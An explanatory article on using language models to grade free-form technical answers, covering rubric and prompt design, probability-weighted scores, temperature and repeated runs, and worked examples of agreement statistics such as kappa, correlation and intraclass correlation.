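# Language models as graders of long technical answers: agreement with human raters and the problem of extreme scores

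## Why language models are used to grade technical answers

A free-form technical answer is an explanation that the respondent writes in their own words, such as a student's account of why a bridge sways in the wind or a chatbot's reply to a question about how a vaccine works. Teachers score such answers to give marks, and researchers who evaluate AI systems score them to test a system's knowledge. For a long time the only dependable method was to have someone who knew the subject read every answer. Since 2023 many teachers and evaluators have instead used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They give the model the question, the answer and instructions, and use the number it returns in place of a human rating.

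A grader is a language model used to score answers, though much of the literature uses the term "judge" or "autograder". The grader receives a rubric, which is a set of written instructions for what earns each score, and often a reference answer, which is a correct answer to compare against. The score is usually on an ordinal scale, such as 1 to 5, where higher scores are better but the steps between them need not be equal.

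### A question about hash tables

A hash table is a common way for a program to store items so that it can find each one again by its name, or key. Suppose an examiner asks why looking up a key in a hash table takes constant time on average, and when it does not. "Constant time" means that a lookup takes about as long in a table of a million items as in a table of a hundred. The reference answer has four elements:

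1. A hash function, which is a fixed calculation on the key, maps each key to one of many numbered buckets, so the program goes straight to one bucket and ignores the rest.
2. The buckets stay short on average while the table is not too full.
3. Different keys can land in the same bucket (a collision), and if many do, the program has to search through them and lookup becomes slow.
4. When the table fills up, the program moves everything into a larger one. This is slow, but rare enough that the cost averages out.

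A respondent writes:

> The hash function turns the key into a bucket number, so the program only has to look in one bucket. As long as the table isn't too full, the buckets stay short. Sometimes the program has to move everything into a bigger table, which is slow, but this happens so rarely that the average time stays low. A good hash function makes collisions impossible, so lookup always takes constant time.

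Three of the four elements are present and correct, but the last sentence is false. There are normally far more possible keys than buckets, so some keys have to share a bucket, and a programmer can rule out collisions only in special cases, such as when they know every key in advance. The mistake also makes half of the reply wrong, because the examiner asked when lookup is slow and the respondent in effect answered "never".

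### What multiple choice and word matching miss

The examiner could avoid reading explanations by offering a list of options. Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple choice in 1916 as a faster alternative to grading essays, and it still dominates the testing of language models. But picking a correct answer is a different task from producing one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with ten options per question, it succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, because something in the wording of the wrong options distinguished them from the right one. A respondent who believes that collisions are impossible might likewise tick "slow when many keys collide" because the phrase looks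 familiar, and the examiner would not learn of the error.

When a question has no answer options, someone has to decide whether the written response is correct. Chandak and colleagues define this formally as deciding whether a response *R* belongs to *A*, the set of all correct answers to the question. If *A* has one member, such as a date or a name, a computer can compare the two strings. For an explanation, *A* contains every correct wording, and nobody can list them all. The hash-table answer is even harder to grade because it doesn't fall simply inside or outside *A*, and string comparison can't give it the partial credit it deserves.

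Measures of word overlap do give partial scores. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from summarisation, measures similar overlap, and its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order. Neither accounts for meaning, so a correct answer in unexpected words can score zero. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) points out that BLEU is zero whenever two answers have no words in common. Wrong answers can also score well if they use the expected words. Changing "impossible" to "rare" and "always" to "usually" would correct the last sentence of the hash-table answer but barely change its overlap with the reference.

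Automatic measures such as ROUGE can give misleading scores to long answers. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) studied questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0 on ROUGE-L, while a real question-answering system of the time scored 16.1. The researchers' own system scored 24.4, above the 21.2 of the longest human-written answers, but people who compared the two preferred the human answer by 68% to 14%. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) tested a range of automatic measures on long answers and found that all of them agreed with people much less than people agree with each other.

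Newer measures compare numerical representations of meaning, so a paraphrase no longer counts as a miss. They still give an answer credit for being on topic, even when it is wrong. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a study of language models on Greek school examinations, reports that a completely wrong mathematics answer scored 0.70 out of 1 on BERTScore, one of these measures. A language model grading the same answer gave it 0.

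### The cost of expert raters, and GPT-4 as a substitute

Human experts can tell a paraphrase from a mistake, but they are slow. In *Exposía* (2026), a collection of student research proposals, instructors needed one to two hours to grade each proposal against their criteria. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on professional work, experts took over an hour on average to compare finished pieces of work each time. Shorter answers take less time, but if twenty models each answered 500 questions, grading the 10,000 answers at ten minutes each would still take nearly 1,700 hours of expert time, most of a working year.

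Hiring cheaper raters does not solve this. Most of the raters whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed were computer science graduate students. They were often unfamiliar with the technical topics and so had trouble telling whether an answer was correct. They found it especially hard when part of an answer was right and the rest contradicted it, as in the hash-table answer.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, made a general-purpose model a plausible grader. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the bottom 10% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and it did well on exams in subjects from biology to economics. So one model had some knowledge of most subjects a grader might need, and could also follow a rubric in ordinary language. OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to sort the outputs of a model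 in training into categories from a human-written rubric, and fed the results back into the training. According to the same report, however, GPT-4 makes up facts and makes reasoning errors.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) reported that when GPT-4 sorted short answers into three classes, it agreed with the correct classification more closely than expert raters agreed with one another.

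Zheng and colleagues also found that, in a small test on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems by itself, but the wrong solution misled it. When the researchers supplied a reference answer, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The main reason to give a grader a reference answer is that checking an answer against a correct one is usually easier than working out whether it is correct without one.

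A grader with a reference answer still needs a rubric. Chandak and colleagues found that recent models, even small ones, could match answers to a reference about as reliably as people can, but they tested this only on questions with a single correct answer. This restriction removed more than half of the questions. There are many correct ways to explain hash tables, and an explanation can be partly wrong, so someone has to write down how much each part is worth.

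The financial case for model graders has grown since GPT-4. *PaperBench* (2025), which grades attempts to reproduce whole research papers, put the cost of its model grader at about $66 per attempt, well below the price of an expert. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports that grading 48 shorter answers in biology cost $240 with a nonexpert human and 16 cents with GPT-4.1.

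### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

The 80% agreement in the study by Zheng and colleagues comes from pairwise comparison, in which the grader is given two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. It does not show that a model can do single-answer grading, in which the grader is given one answer and assigns a score. The same caution applies to the automated grader in *GDPval*, which agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other on 71%.

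Comparing two answers can reveal small differences that separate scores would hide, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than comparisons when the grading model changes. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and the winning answer can still be wrong. If two respondents both write that collisions are impossible, a comparison will reward the better writer and not record the error they share. A teacher with only one student's answer has nothing to compare it with. To find out how accurate a technical answer is, the grader has to score it by itself, usually on an ordinal scale.

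### Repeatability, agreement and correctness

Anyone who relies on such a score needs to know whether the grader would give it again, whether human raters would give it too, and whether it is correct. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for the others.

Repeatability is the easiest to check, since it takes only a second run, but it is also the weakest evidence. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B, a small model by current standards, score 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. The model gave 97.3% of the answers exactly the same score each time. But its scores were 23 points too high on average, and their correlation with the average human rating was only 0.275, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The nine human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967.

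Larger models can also be repeatable but biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on pairwise comparisons and found two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, that were highly repeatable but strongly biased towards answers in one position. A model that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Repeatability still matters, because a grader whose scores vary randomly is no use either, but it doesn't show that the scores are right.

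Even strong language models can disagree with human raters. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), teaching assistants and then several recent models marked 56 student projects out of 100 points. On average, Claude Opus 5.5's marks were 41 points lower than the assistants' and GPT-6 Sol's were 48 points lower. Opus 5.5's marks still correlated with the assistants' at 0.74, so it tended to favour the same projects. The models used a slightly modified rubric and had no report on whether the students' code ran, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison also doesn't establish whether the models were too harsh or the assistants too lenient.

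Human ratings are only a stand-in for the correct mark. Experts disagree with each other. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of answers on German tax law, two of the three human evaluators agreed moderately with each other and hardly at all with the third. Raters can also make the same mistake, and averaging their ratings will not remove it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people's overall ratings give too little weight to factual errors, and that a confident tone affects how many errors people notice. Hurried raters may be lenient towards the false claim that a good hash function makes collisions impossible, because it sounds more confident than the true claim that a good hash function keeps collisions rare. A language model that matched those raters perfectly would be equally lenient.

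Researchers can test whether a grader's scores reflect correctness without using human raters, by inserting errors into answers themselves. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a procedure that adds more and more factual mistakes to answers and checks whether the scores fall accordingly. In that study, the language-model graders generally tracked the added errors less well than the other techniques tested. This method establishes which of two versions of an answer should score lower, but not how large the difference should be.

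The only difficulty in grading the hash-table answer is deciding how much to deduct. Two competent examiners could agree that three elements are right and that the claim about collisions is false, and still give it different marks out of five. One counts the correct elements and gives it a 4. The other gives it a 2, because a programmer who believed the false claim would not expect slow lookups or guard against them.

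## How a grader turns an answer into a number

Like the two examiners, a language model has to decide how much the false claim about collisions should lower the score. The evaluator can specify this beforehand in the prompt, the text that the model receives. In one grading call, a program sends the prompt, the model writes a reply, and the program extracts the score from it.

### A prompt for the hash-table question

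A short grading prompt might read:

> You are marking a written answer to a computer science question. Judge only whether it is correct and complete. Ignore style and length, and accept any wording that means the same as the reference answer.
>
> QUESTION: Why does looking up a key in a hash table take constant time on average, and when does it not?
>
> REFERENCE ANSWER: (1) A hash function maps each key to a bucket, so the program searches only that bucket. (2) Buckets stay short on average while the table is not too full. (3) Different keys can land in the same bucket, and if many do, lookup becomes slow. (4) Moving everything into a larger table is slow but rare, so it adds little to the average time.
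>
> RUBRIC: Start from 1 and add a point for each element that the answer explains correctly. If the answer makes a false claim about when lookup is slow, give it no more than 2.
>
> SCALE: whole numbers from 1 (no element correct) to 5 (all four correct).
>
> ANSWER TO MARK: (the respondent's text) END OF ANSWER
>
> Explain your decision in two or three sentences. Then write "Score:" and the number.

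Under this rubric the answer earns 4 for its three correct elements, and the false last sentence brings it down to 2.

The opening instruction defines what the model should judge, because a fluent answer might otherwise earn credit for its style. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, grades free-form answers of 100 to 400 words. The paper's example prompt instructs the grader to treat the marking guidance as exhaustive and to accept synonyms and longer descriptions with the same meaning.

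The grader needs to see the question to judge whether the answer responds to it, and the question has to match the guidance. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advise that if the guidance requires two items out of five, the question must ask for two. If the question asks only for the prime minister's name, the guidance should not mention the election date, because a grader may deduct marks for leaving it out. The hash-table prompt has this flaw because its question doesn't mention enlarging the table, so a respondent could answer it well, omit the fourth element and lose a point.

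*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested how much the reference answer contributes to grading. Lin had six inexpensive model configurations grade answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then removed parts of the prompt. Lin measured the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the choice of grader. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The models could still separate good answers from weak ones without the official answer on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but on questions they could check only against that answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third.

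Lin found that models given a reference answer agreed with each other equally well without the rest of the rubric. No human marked these answers, so the study doesn't show whether the models' scores stayed equally close to an examiner's, or that the rest of the rubric is unnecessary. The hash-table reference answer, for example, includes the fact that collisions happen, but not how many marks an answer should lose for denying it.

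The rubric has to specify that decision. The Institute's example prompt uses four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect and no answer. An answer is incorrect if it is "critically misleading", so a grader could mark the hash-table answer partially correct or incorrect, depending on how dangerous the grader considers the last sentence. The cap of 2 in the prompt above removes that choice.

Each level of the scale also needs a description, or the meaning of a 3 is left to the model. The prompt in *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) describes five levels from 0 to 4. A 3 is for answers that match the reference with minor omissions, and a 2 is for moderately relevant answers that contain inaccuracies. The hash-table answer would probably get a 2 on that scale, but so would an answer with several worse mistakes.

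The labels around the answer show where the respondent's text starts and stops. Without them, the model could treat a sentence of the reference answer as part of the response, or give a 5 because the response ends with "Score: 5". The output format puts the number where a program can find it. Leaving the arithmetic to the program is also safer. In *Skill-Mix* (2023), an early study with GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 as graders, the models sometimes awarded points for each criterion and then added them up wrongly.

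Many prompts also include answers that a person has already marked. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used Claude Fable 5.1 to grade student essays from 0 to 10. Each prompt contained two sample essays with suggested scores and reasons, which the human graders had also seen in training. The model scored six qualities of each essay in separate calls, so that one score could not influence the next.

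### Testing the wording

A prompt that seems clear to its writer may still be ambiguous. At the Institute, people or AI systems answer the draft questions, and reviewers then revise the questions and guidance together, usually for two or three rounds. When an answer is hard to grade, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen take it as a sign that the guidance needs work. Changing the prompt improved their grader more than any other technique did. On finished question sets, the grader's agreement with experts typically reached 0.75 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

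The University of Zurich's *Quantitative Analysis* compares seven prompt structures on five models, running each configuration three times. The material came from 2024 university exams, including a finance exam with 200 students and 17 short-answer questions, and political science essays from another 230 students. Four of the prompts required scores on all the criteria in one reply. The simplest required only the scores, and the others added a justification, a general scale with verbal descriptions, or a separate scale for each criterion. The remaining three prompts presented one criterion at a time.

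In the University of Zurich's *Evaluation*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could handle all the criteria at once. Smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B often returned the wrong number of scores or gave inconsistent reasons, though GPT-4o-mini did well with one criterion at a time. *Evaluation* reports agreement with human graders above 80% in most test cases, with the models grading more leniently. It gives no error figures for the individual prompts. The results support simpler prompts for weaker models, but they don't rank the seven structures, and all five models are now old.

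A larger comparison, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), tested 27 prompts, covering every combination of three levels of rubric detail, three kinds of calibration text and three scoring strategies. Agreement with human markers depended on the model, the prompt and the institution, so a prompt that works well at one university needs to be tested again at another.

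### From probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol such as a digit. Before writing each one, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. At the point where the score belongs, most of the probability should fall on the digits 1 to 5. If *q*(*k*) is the probability of the digit *k*, then dividing by the total for all five digits gives the score distribution:

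*p*(*k*) = *q*(*k*) / [*q*(1) + *q*(2) + *q*(3) + *q*(4) + *q*(5)]

An evaluator can reduce this distribution to one number in two common ways:

most probable score = argmax *p*(*k*), the value of *k* with the highest probability

expected score = Σ *k* · *p*(*k*), the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities

Suppose the grader has to give only an accuracy score from 1 to 5, and its prompt has no rule about false claims. The table gives invented but plausible probabilities for the hash-table answer and a corrected version, in which collisions are "rare" and lookup "usually" takes constant time.

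| Answer | *p*(1) | *p*(2) | *p*(3) | *p*(4) | *p*(5) | Most probable score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 5 | 3.30 |
| Corrected | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 5 | 4.28 |

For the original answer, the expected score is 1 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.40 = 3.30. For the corrected answer, it is 4.28. Someone who saw only the most probable scores would conclude that the two answers were equally good and that neither contained a mistake. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes that two distributions can have the same most probable score but different expected scores.

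The expected score discards information too. The hash-table answer's expected score of 3.3 looks mediocre, even though the model gave a 3 only a 10% chance. An answer with a 70% chance of a 3 and a 30% chance of a 4 would have the same expected score. The two answers differ in standard deviation, a measure of spread, which is 1.7 points for the hash-table answer and 0.5 for the other. Averaging also treats the steps of the scale as equal, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee.

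### G-Eval and the dominant digit

This form of probability-weighted scoring comes from *G-EVAL* (2023), in which Liu, Iter and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate news summaries and chatbot replies. They adopted it because models usually returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied, and because one digit usually dominated the scores on some tasks.

Liu and colleagues give 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 as their example of the dominant score. They objected that scores varied too little to follow human ratings, which can happen as easily when scores cluster in the middle of the scale as when they cluster at the top. G-Eval is therefore evidence that ratings can concentrate on one level, but not that they gather at the two ends.

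On news summaries, weighting raised the rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings only slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514, averaged over four qualities such as coherence. It lowered Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, from 0.446 to 0.418, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the way tau treats ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) later found, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, that weighted averaging was more accurate than taking the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

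GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it score each text 20 times and estimated each digit's probability as the share of runs that returned it. Token probabilities were available for later OpenAI models, and *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) computes the expected score from GPT-4o's probabilities on a scale of 0 to 100. If the model gives "30" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40%, the expected score is 34.

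*Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports that a commercial interface reveals only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. That leaves room for every score on a five-point scale, but not for all 101 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

A worse problem arises when the model is about to write something other than a score. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models prompts that each quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked for a forecast as one of five numbers. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question. The five permitted numbers together typically had about a quadrillionth of the probability. Dividing their probabilities by that total still produced a normal-looking forecast. In a related test with three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted the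 outcome no better than chance.

A grading prompt also quotes a question, and the model may start to answer it or open with a word such as "The". Evaluators can check for this by adding up *q*(1) to *q*(5) before dividing. Guo and colleagues treat a typical total below 0.5 as a warning. They also found that writing the start of the model's reply raised the total above 0.5 for all nine models they tested. In the hash-table prompt, the evaluator could drop the explanation and begin the reply with "Score: ", so that a digit is the natural next token.

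### Reasoning before the score

The hash-table prompt has the model write an explanation and then a score. A model calculates each token from all the text before it, so the explanation influences the score, which it could not do if the score came first.

Writing an explanation first lets the model check the elements one by one, which makes it more likely to catch the false sentence. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that step-by-step reasoning and marked examples significantly improved their grader. But reasoning also changes what the score distribution means. Suppose the model writes that the claim about collisions is a serious error. Nearly all the probability then falls on low scores. In another run it might write that the answer is mostly right, and the probability moves to 4. The model's uncertainty now lies mainly in which explanation it writes. If *P*(*r*) is the probability of an explanation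 *r*, the full score distribution is an average over all the explanations the model might have written:

*p*(*k*) = Σ *P*(*r*) · *p*(*k* | *r*)

The digit probabilities after a single explanation give only *p*(*k* | *r*), the distribution of scores for that explanation. This distribution can put nearly all the probability on one score even if another run would produce a different one.

Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing. When GPT-4o scored answers on a nine-point scale, the standard deviation of its score distribution averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 when it reasoned first. This narrowing is one possible cause of extreme ratings. In 30 of 40 cases, expected scores also identified the better of two answers more accurately when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. Those tests used models from 2024, most of them small, and measured preferences between answers, so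 they don't contradict the Institute's experience with detailed marking guidance.

G-Eval's "chain of thought" is a list of evaluation steps that the model writes from the criteria, not reasoning about a particular answer. The list goes into the prompt, which ends with a form for scores only. In Liu and colleagues' test on summaries, leaving out the steps lowered GPT-4's correlation with human ratings from 0.514 to 0.500.

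### Temperature and repeated runs

The model's probabilities do not yet determine which digit it writes. That depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature *T*, the probability of writing the score *k* is:

*p*(*k*)^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*(*j*)^(1/*T*), where the sum runs over all the possible scores *j*

At a temperature of 1, the model writes each digit with the probability it assigns to that digit. The original hash-table answer would get a 5 in 40% of runs and a 1 in 30%, and two runs would give the same score only 29% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of 5s to 56%. At zero, where the formula no longer applies directly, the model always picks the most probable digit, so the answer gets a 5 in every run.

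Setting the temperature to zero makes the score repeatable but no more accurate. The model's probabilities stay the same, including the 30% chance of a 1, but the evaluator now sees only the 5. If the correct mark under the examiner's rubric is 2, the grader is wrong by three points on every run.

A grader can give the same answer different scores on different runs, even at a temperature of zero. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a developer's guide, reports that Anthropic said this setting never guaranteed identical outputs. When the model reasons before scoring, a small difference early in the explanation can lead to a different score.

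Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen saw no notable improvement from adjusting the temperature. Grading each answer several times and taking the most common score helped, though less than improving the prompt. Five runs were often enough, and more than ten added little. In Zurich, repeated runs made GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B more consistent but did little for the Claude models, which were already consistent.

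How the evaluator combines the runs matters as much as how many runs there are. Over many runs at a temperature of 1, the most common score for the original hash-table answer will be 5, and the average will approach 3.3. Taking the most common score therefore loses the same information as taking the most probable digit.

Repeated runs matter more now because many current models no longer offer the alternatives. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, often don't give users access to token probabilities or let them change the temperature. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI models on Azure lists both settings as unsupported for reasoning models. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer quotes an error message saying that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models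 from many companies, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from Claude Opus 4.7, and the same restriction applies to Claude Sonnet 5. The rules differ between models, as OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page notes. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), researchers could set the temperature of GPT-4.1-mini close to zero but could not control that of o3-mini.

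With a model of this kind, an evaluator who wants the score distribution has to estimate it by running the grader repeatedly, as Liu and colleagues did. Unlike token probabilities read after a single explanation, this estimate covers the different conclusions the model might reach, because each run contains new reasoning. But it takes a lot of compute and is fairly rough. For the original hash-table answer, the average of 20 runs would typically miss the true expected score by about 0.4 points, and halving that error would take 80 runs.

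## How agreement with human raters is measured

To test whether a grader's scores can replace human ones, an evaluator has people and the grader score the same sample of answers, then compares the results. Many statistics can summarize that comparison in one number. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and reported that evaluators commonly use kappa or the intraclass correlation for ratings in categories or levels, and ordinary correlation for continuous scores. Each of these measures is insensitive to some kind of error, and several can fail to detect that a grader gives only the lowest or the highest score.

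### Two sets of 100 answers

Suppose a grader gives a 1 to every answer that a human examiner rated 1 or 2, a 5 to every answer the examiner rated 4 or 5, and splits the threes evenly between 1 and 5. This grader marks two sets of 100 answers. In Case A, most answers are completely right or completely wrong, and the examiner gave 45 ones, 10 threes and 45 fives. In Case B, the examiner gave 20 of each score.

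| Human score | Case A: answers | Grader gave 1 | Grader gave 5 | Case B: answers | Grader gave 1 | Grader gave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Human marks can look much like Case A. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026), instructors gave most answers about Linux commands either no credit or nearly full marks.

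### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which the grader and the human gave the same score:

exact agreement = number of matching scores / number of answers

Exact agreement, the share of answers to which the grader and the examiner give the same score, is 90% in Case A and 40% in Case B. This measure doesn't account for the size of errors, so giving a 5 to an answer the examiner rated 4 counts the same as giving a 5 to one the examiner rated 1. It also includes matches that need no judgement. If the examiner rated 90 of 100 answers 5, a grader that gave every answer a 5 would reach 90%.

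Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect if the two lists of scores were unrelated:

kappa = [*P*(observed) − *P*(chance)] / [1 − *P*(chance)]

Here *P*(observed) is the exact agreement. *P*(chance) is the sum, over all score levels, of the share of human scores at that level times the share of grader scores at that level. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the grader that always gives a 5, *P*(chance) is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which equals *P*(observed), so kappa is 0.

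In Case A, the ones and the fives each add 0.45 × 0.50 to *P*(chance), and the threes add nothing because the grader never gives a 3. *P*(chance) is therefore 0.45, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.82. In Case B, *P*(chance) is 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.20, and kappa is (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25.

Correcting for chance can lower the agreement figure considerably. On one set of pairwise comparisons, Norman and colleagues equate 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48. But kappa still gives every mismatch the same weight, whether the grader is wrong by one point or four.

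### Quadratic weighted kappa

On an ordinal scale, a near miss should cost less than a large error. Quadratic weighted kappa does this by squaring the gap between the two scores, so an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − *D*(observed) / *D*(chance)

*D*(observed) is the average squared difference between the human's and the grader's scores for the same answer. *D*(chance) is the same average over every possible pairing of a human score with a grader score.

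In Case A, the grader is two points off on ten answers, so *D*(observed) is 10 × 4 / 100 = 0.4. Half of the grader's scores are 1 and half are 5, so a human score of 1 or 5 is at a squared distance of 0 from half of them and 16 from the other half, an average of 8. A human score of 3 is at a squared distance of 4 from all of them. *D*(chance) is therefore 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6, and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4 / 7.6 = 0.95.

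In Case B, 40 answers are one point off and 20 are two points off, so *D*(observed) is (40 × 1 + 20 × 4) / 100 = 1.2. The average squared distance between a human score of 2 or 4 and the grader's scores is 5, so *D*(chance) is 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 6. Weighted kappa is 1 − 1.2 / 6 = 0.80.

In Case B, the grader gives the wrong score to 60 of the 100 answers but still has a weighted kappa of 0.80, partly because using only the ends of the scale raises *D*(chance). If the grader had spread its scores as evenly as the examiner did, *D*(chance) would have been 4, and the same mean squared error would have given a weighted kappa of 0.70.

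The value of weighted kappa also depends on the choice of weights. The linear version uses the gap between two scores instead of its square. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) defines the unweighted, linear and quadratic versions. In Case B, unweighted kappa is 0.25, linear kappa is 0.60 and quadratic kappa is 0.80.

### Correlation

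Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists of scores follow a straight line. If *h* is the human score for an answer, *g* is the grader's score, and *h̄* and *ḡ* are the averages of the two lists, then:

*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*g* − *ḡ*) / √[Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*g* − *ḡ*)²]

In both cases, the human scores and the grader's scores average 3. In Case A, 90 answers have either both scores two points above the average or both two points below it, so each of these answers adds 4 to the numerator. The result is 360 / √(360 × 400) = 0.95. In Case B, the ones and fives add 4 each and the twos and fours add 2 each, which gives 240 / √(200 × 400) = 0.85.

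Answers with a human score of 3 add nothing to the numerator of the correlation formula, whatever score the grader gives them, because 3 is the average human score. Errors on these answers lower the correlation only by widening the spread of the grader's scores.

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores, with tied answers sharing their average rank. It does not assume that the steps of the scale are equal, and in these two cases it gives the same values as Pearson. But 100 answers on a five-point scale produce many ties, and the grader here gives only two distinct scores. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers dispute how well rank correlations handle ties.

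Neither kind of correlation detects a constant error. If a grader always scores one point below the examiner, both correlations are 1, even though the grader never gives the same score as the examiner.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation comes in one version that counts a constant error and one that ignores it. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, model each score as an overall average, plus the quality of the answer, plus the rater's constant bias, plus noise. If *V* stands for the variance that each part contributes, then:

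absolute agreement = *V*(answers) / [*V*(answers) + *V*(bias) + *V*(noise)]

consistency = *V*(answers) / [*V*(answers) + *V*(noise)]

Consistency, unlike absolute agreement, is not affected by a rater's overall harshness or leniency. Suppose an examiner scores 100 answers, with 25 at each whole-number score from 2 to 5, and the grader always gives one point less. Consistency is 1, but absolute agreement is only 0.72. Liljequist and colleagues treat a consistency value well above the absolute agreement value as a sign of bias, and they advise reporting both when there is bias.

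The gap between correlation and absolute agreement can be large in practice. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a grader counting errors in summaries of patient records had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the human annotator but an absolute agreement of 0.11, because its counts were far too high.

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues use the consistency version to compare models with instructors. They argue that a constant offset is easy to correct by adding the same number to every score, while a wrong ordering is not. This makes sense for a grader that is merely strict, but it doesn't help with one that uses only 1 and 5. The grader in Cases A and B has no overall bias, so the two versions give practically the same value, 0.95 in Case A and 0.80 in Case B. The formula counts the grader's errors as noise, even though they follow a simple rule.

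### Average error and the Bland–Altman plot

Mean absolute error is the average gap in points:

mean absolute error = Σ|*g* − *h*| / number of answers

The average error is 10 × 2 / 100 = 0.2 points in Case A and (40 × 1 + 20 × 2) / 100 = 0.8 points in Case B. Dividing by the scale's width of 4 gives normalised errors of 0.05 and 0.20. A teacher can understand these figures more easily than a kappa, but can't tell from them where the errors are. An average of 0.2 could mean that the grader is one point off on one in five answers, or two points off on one in ten.

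Mean absolute error also does not show the direction of errors. The average of *g* − *h* shows whether a grader is too harsh or too lenient overall. In both cases this average is zero because the positive and negative errors cancel out.

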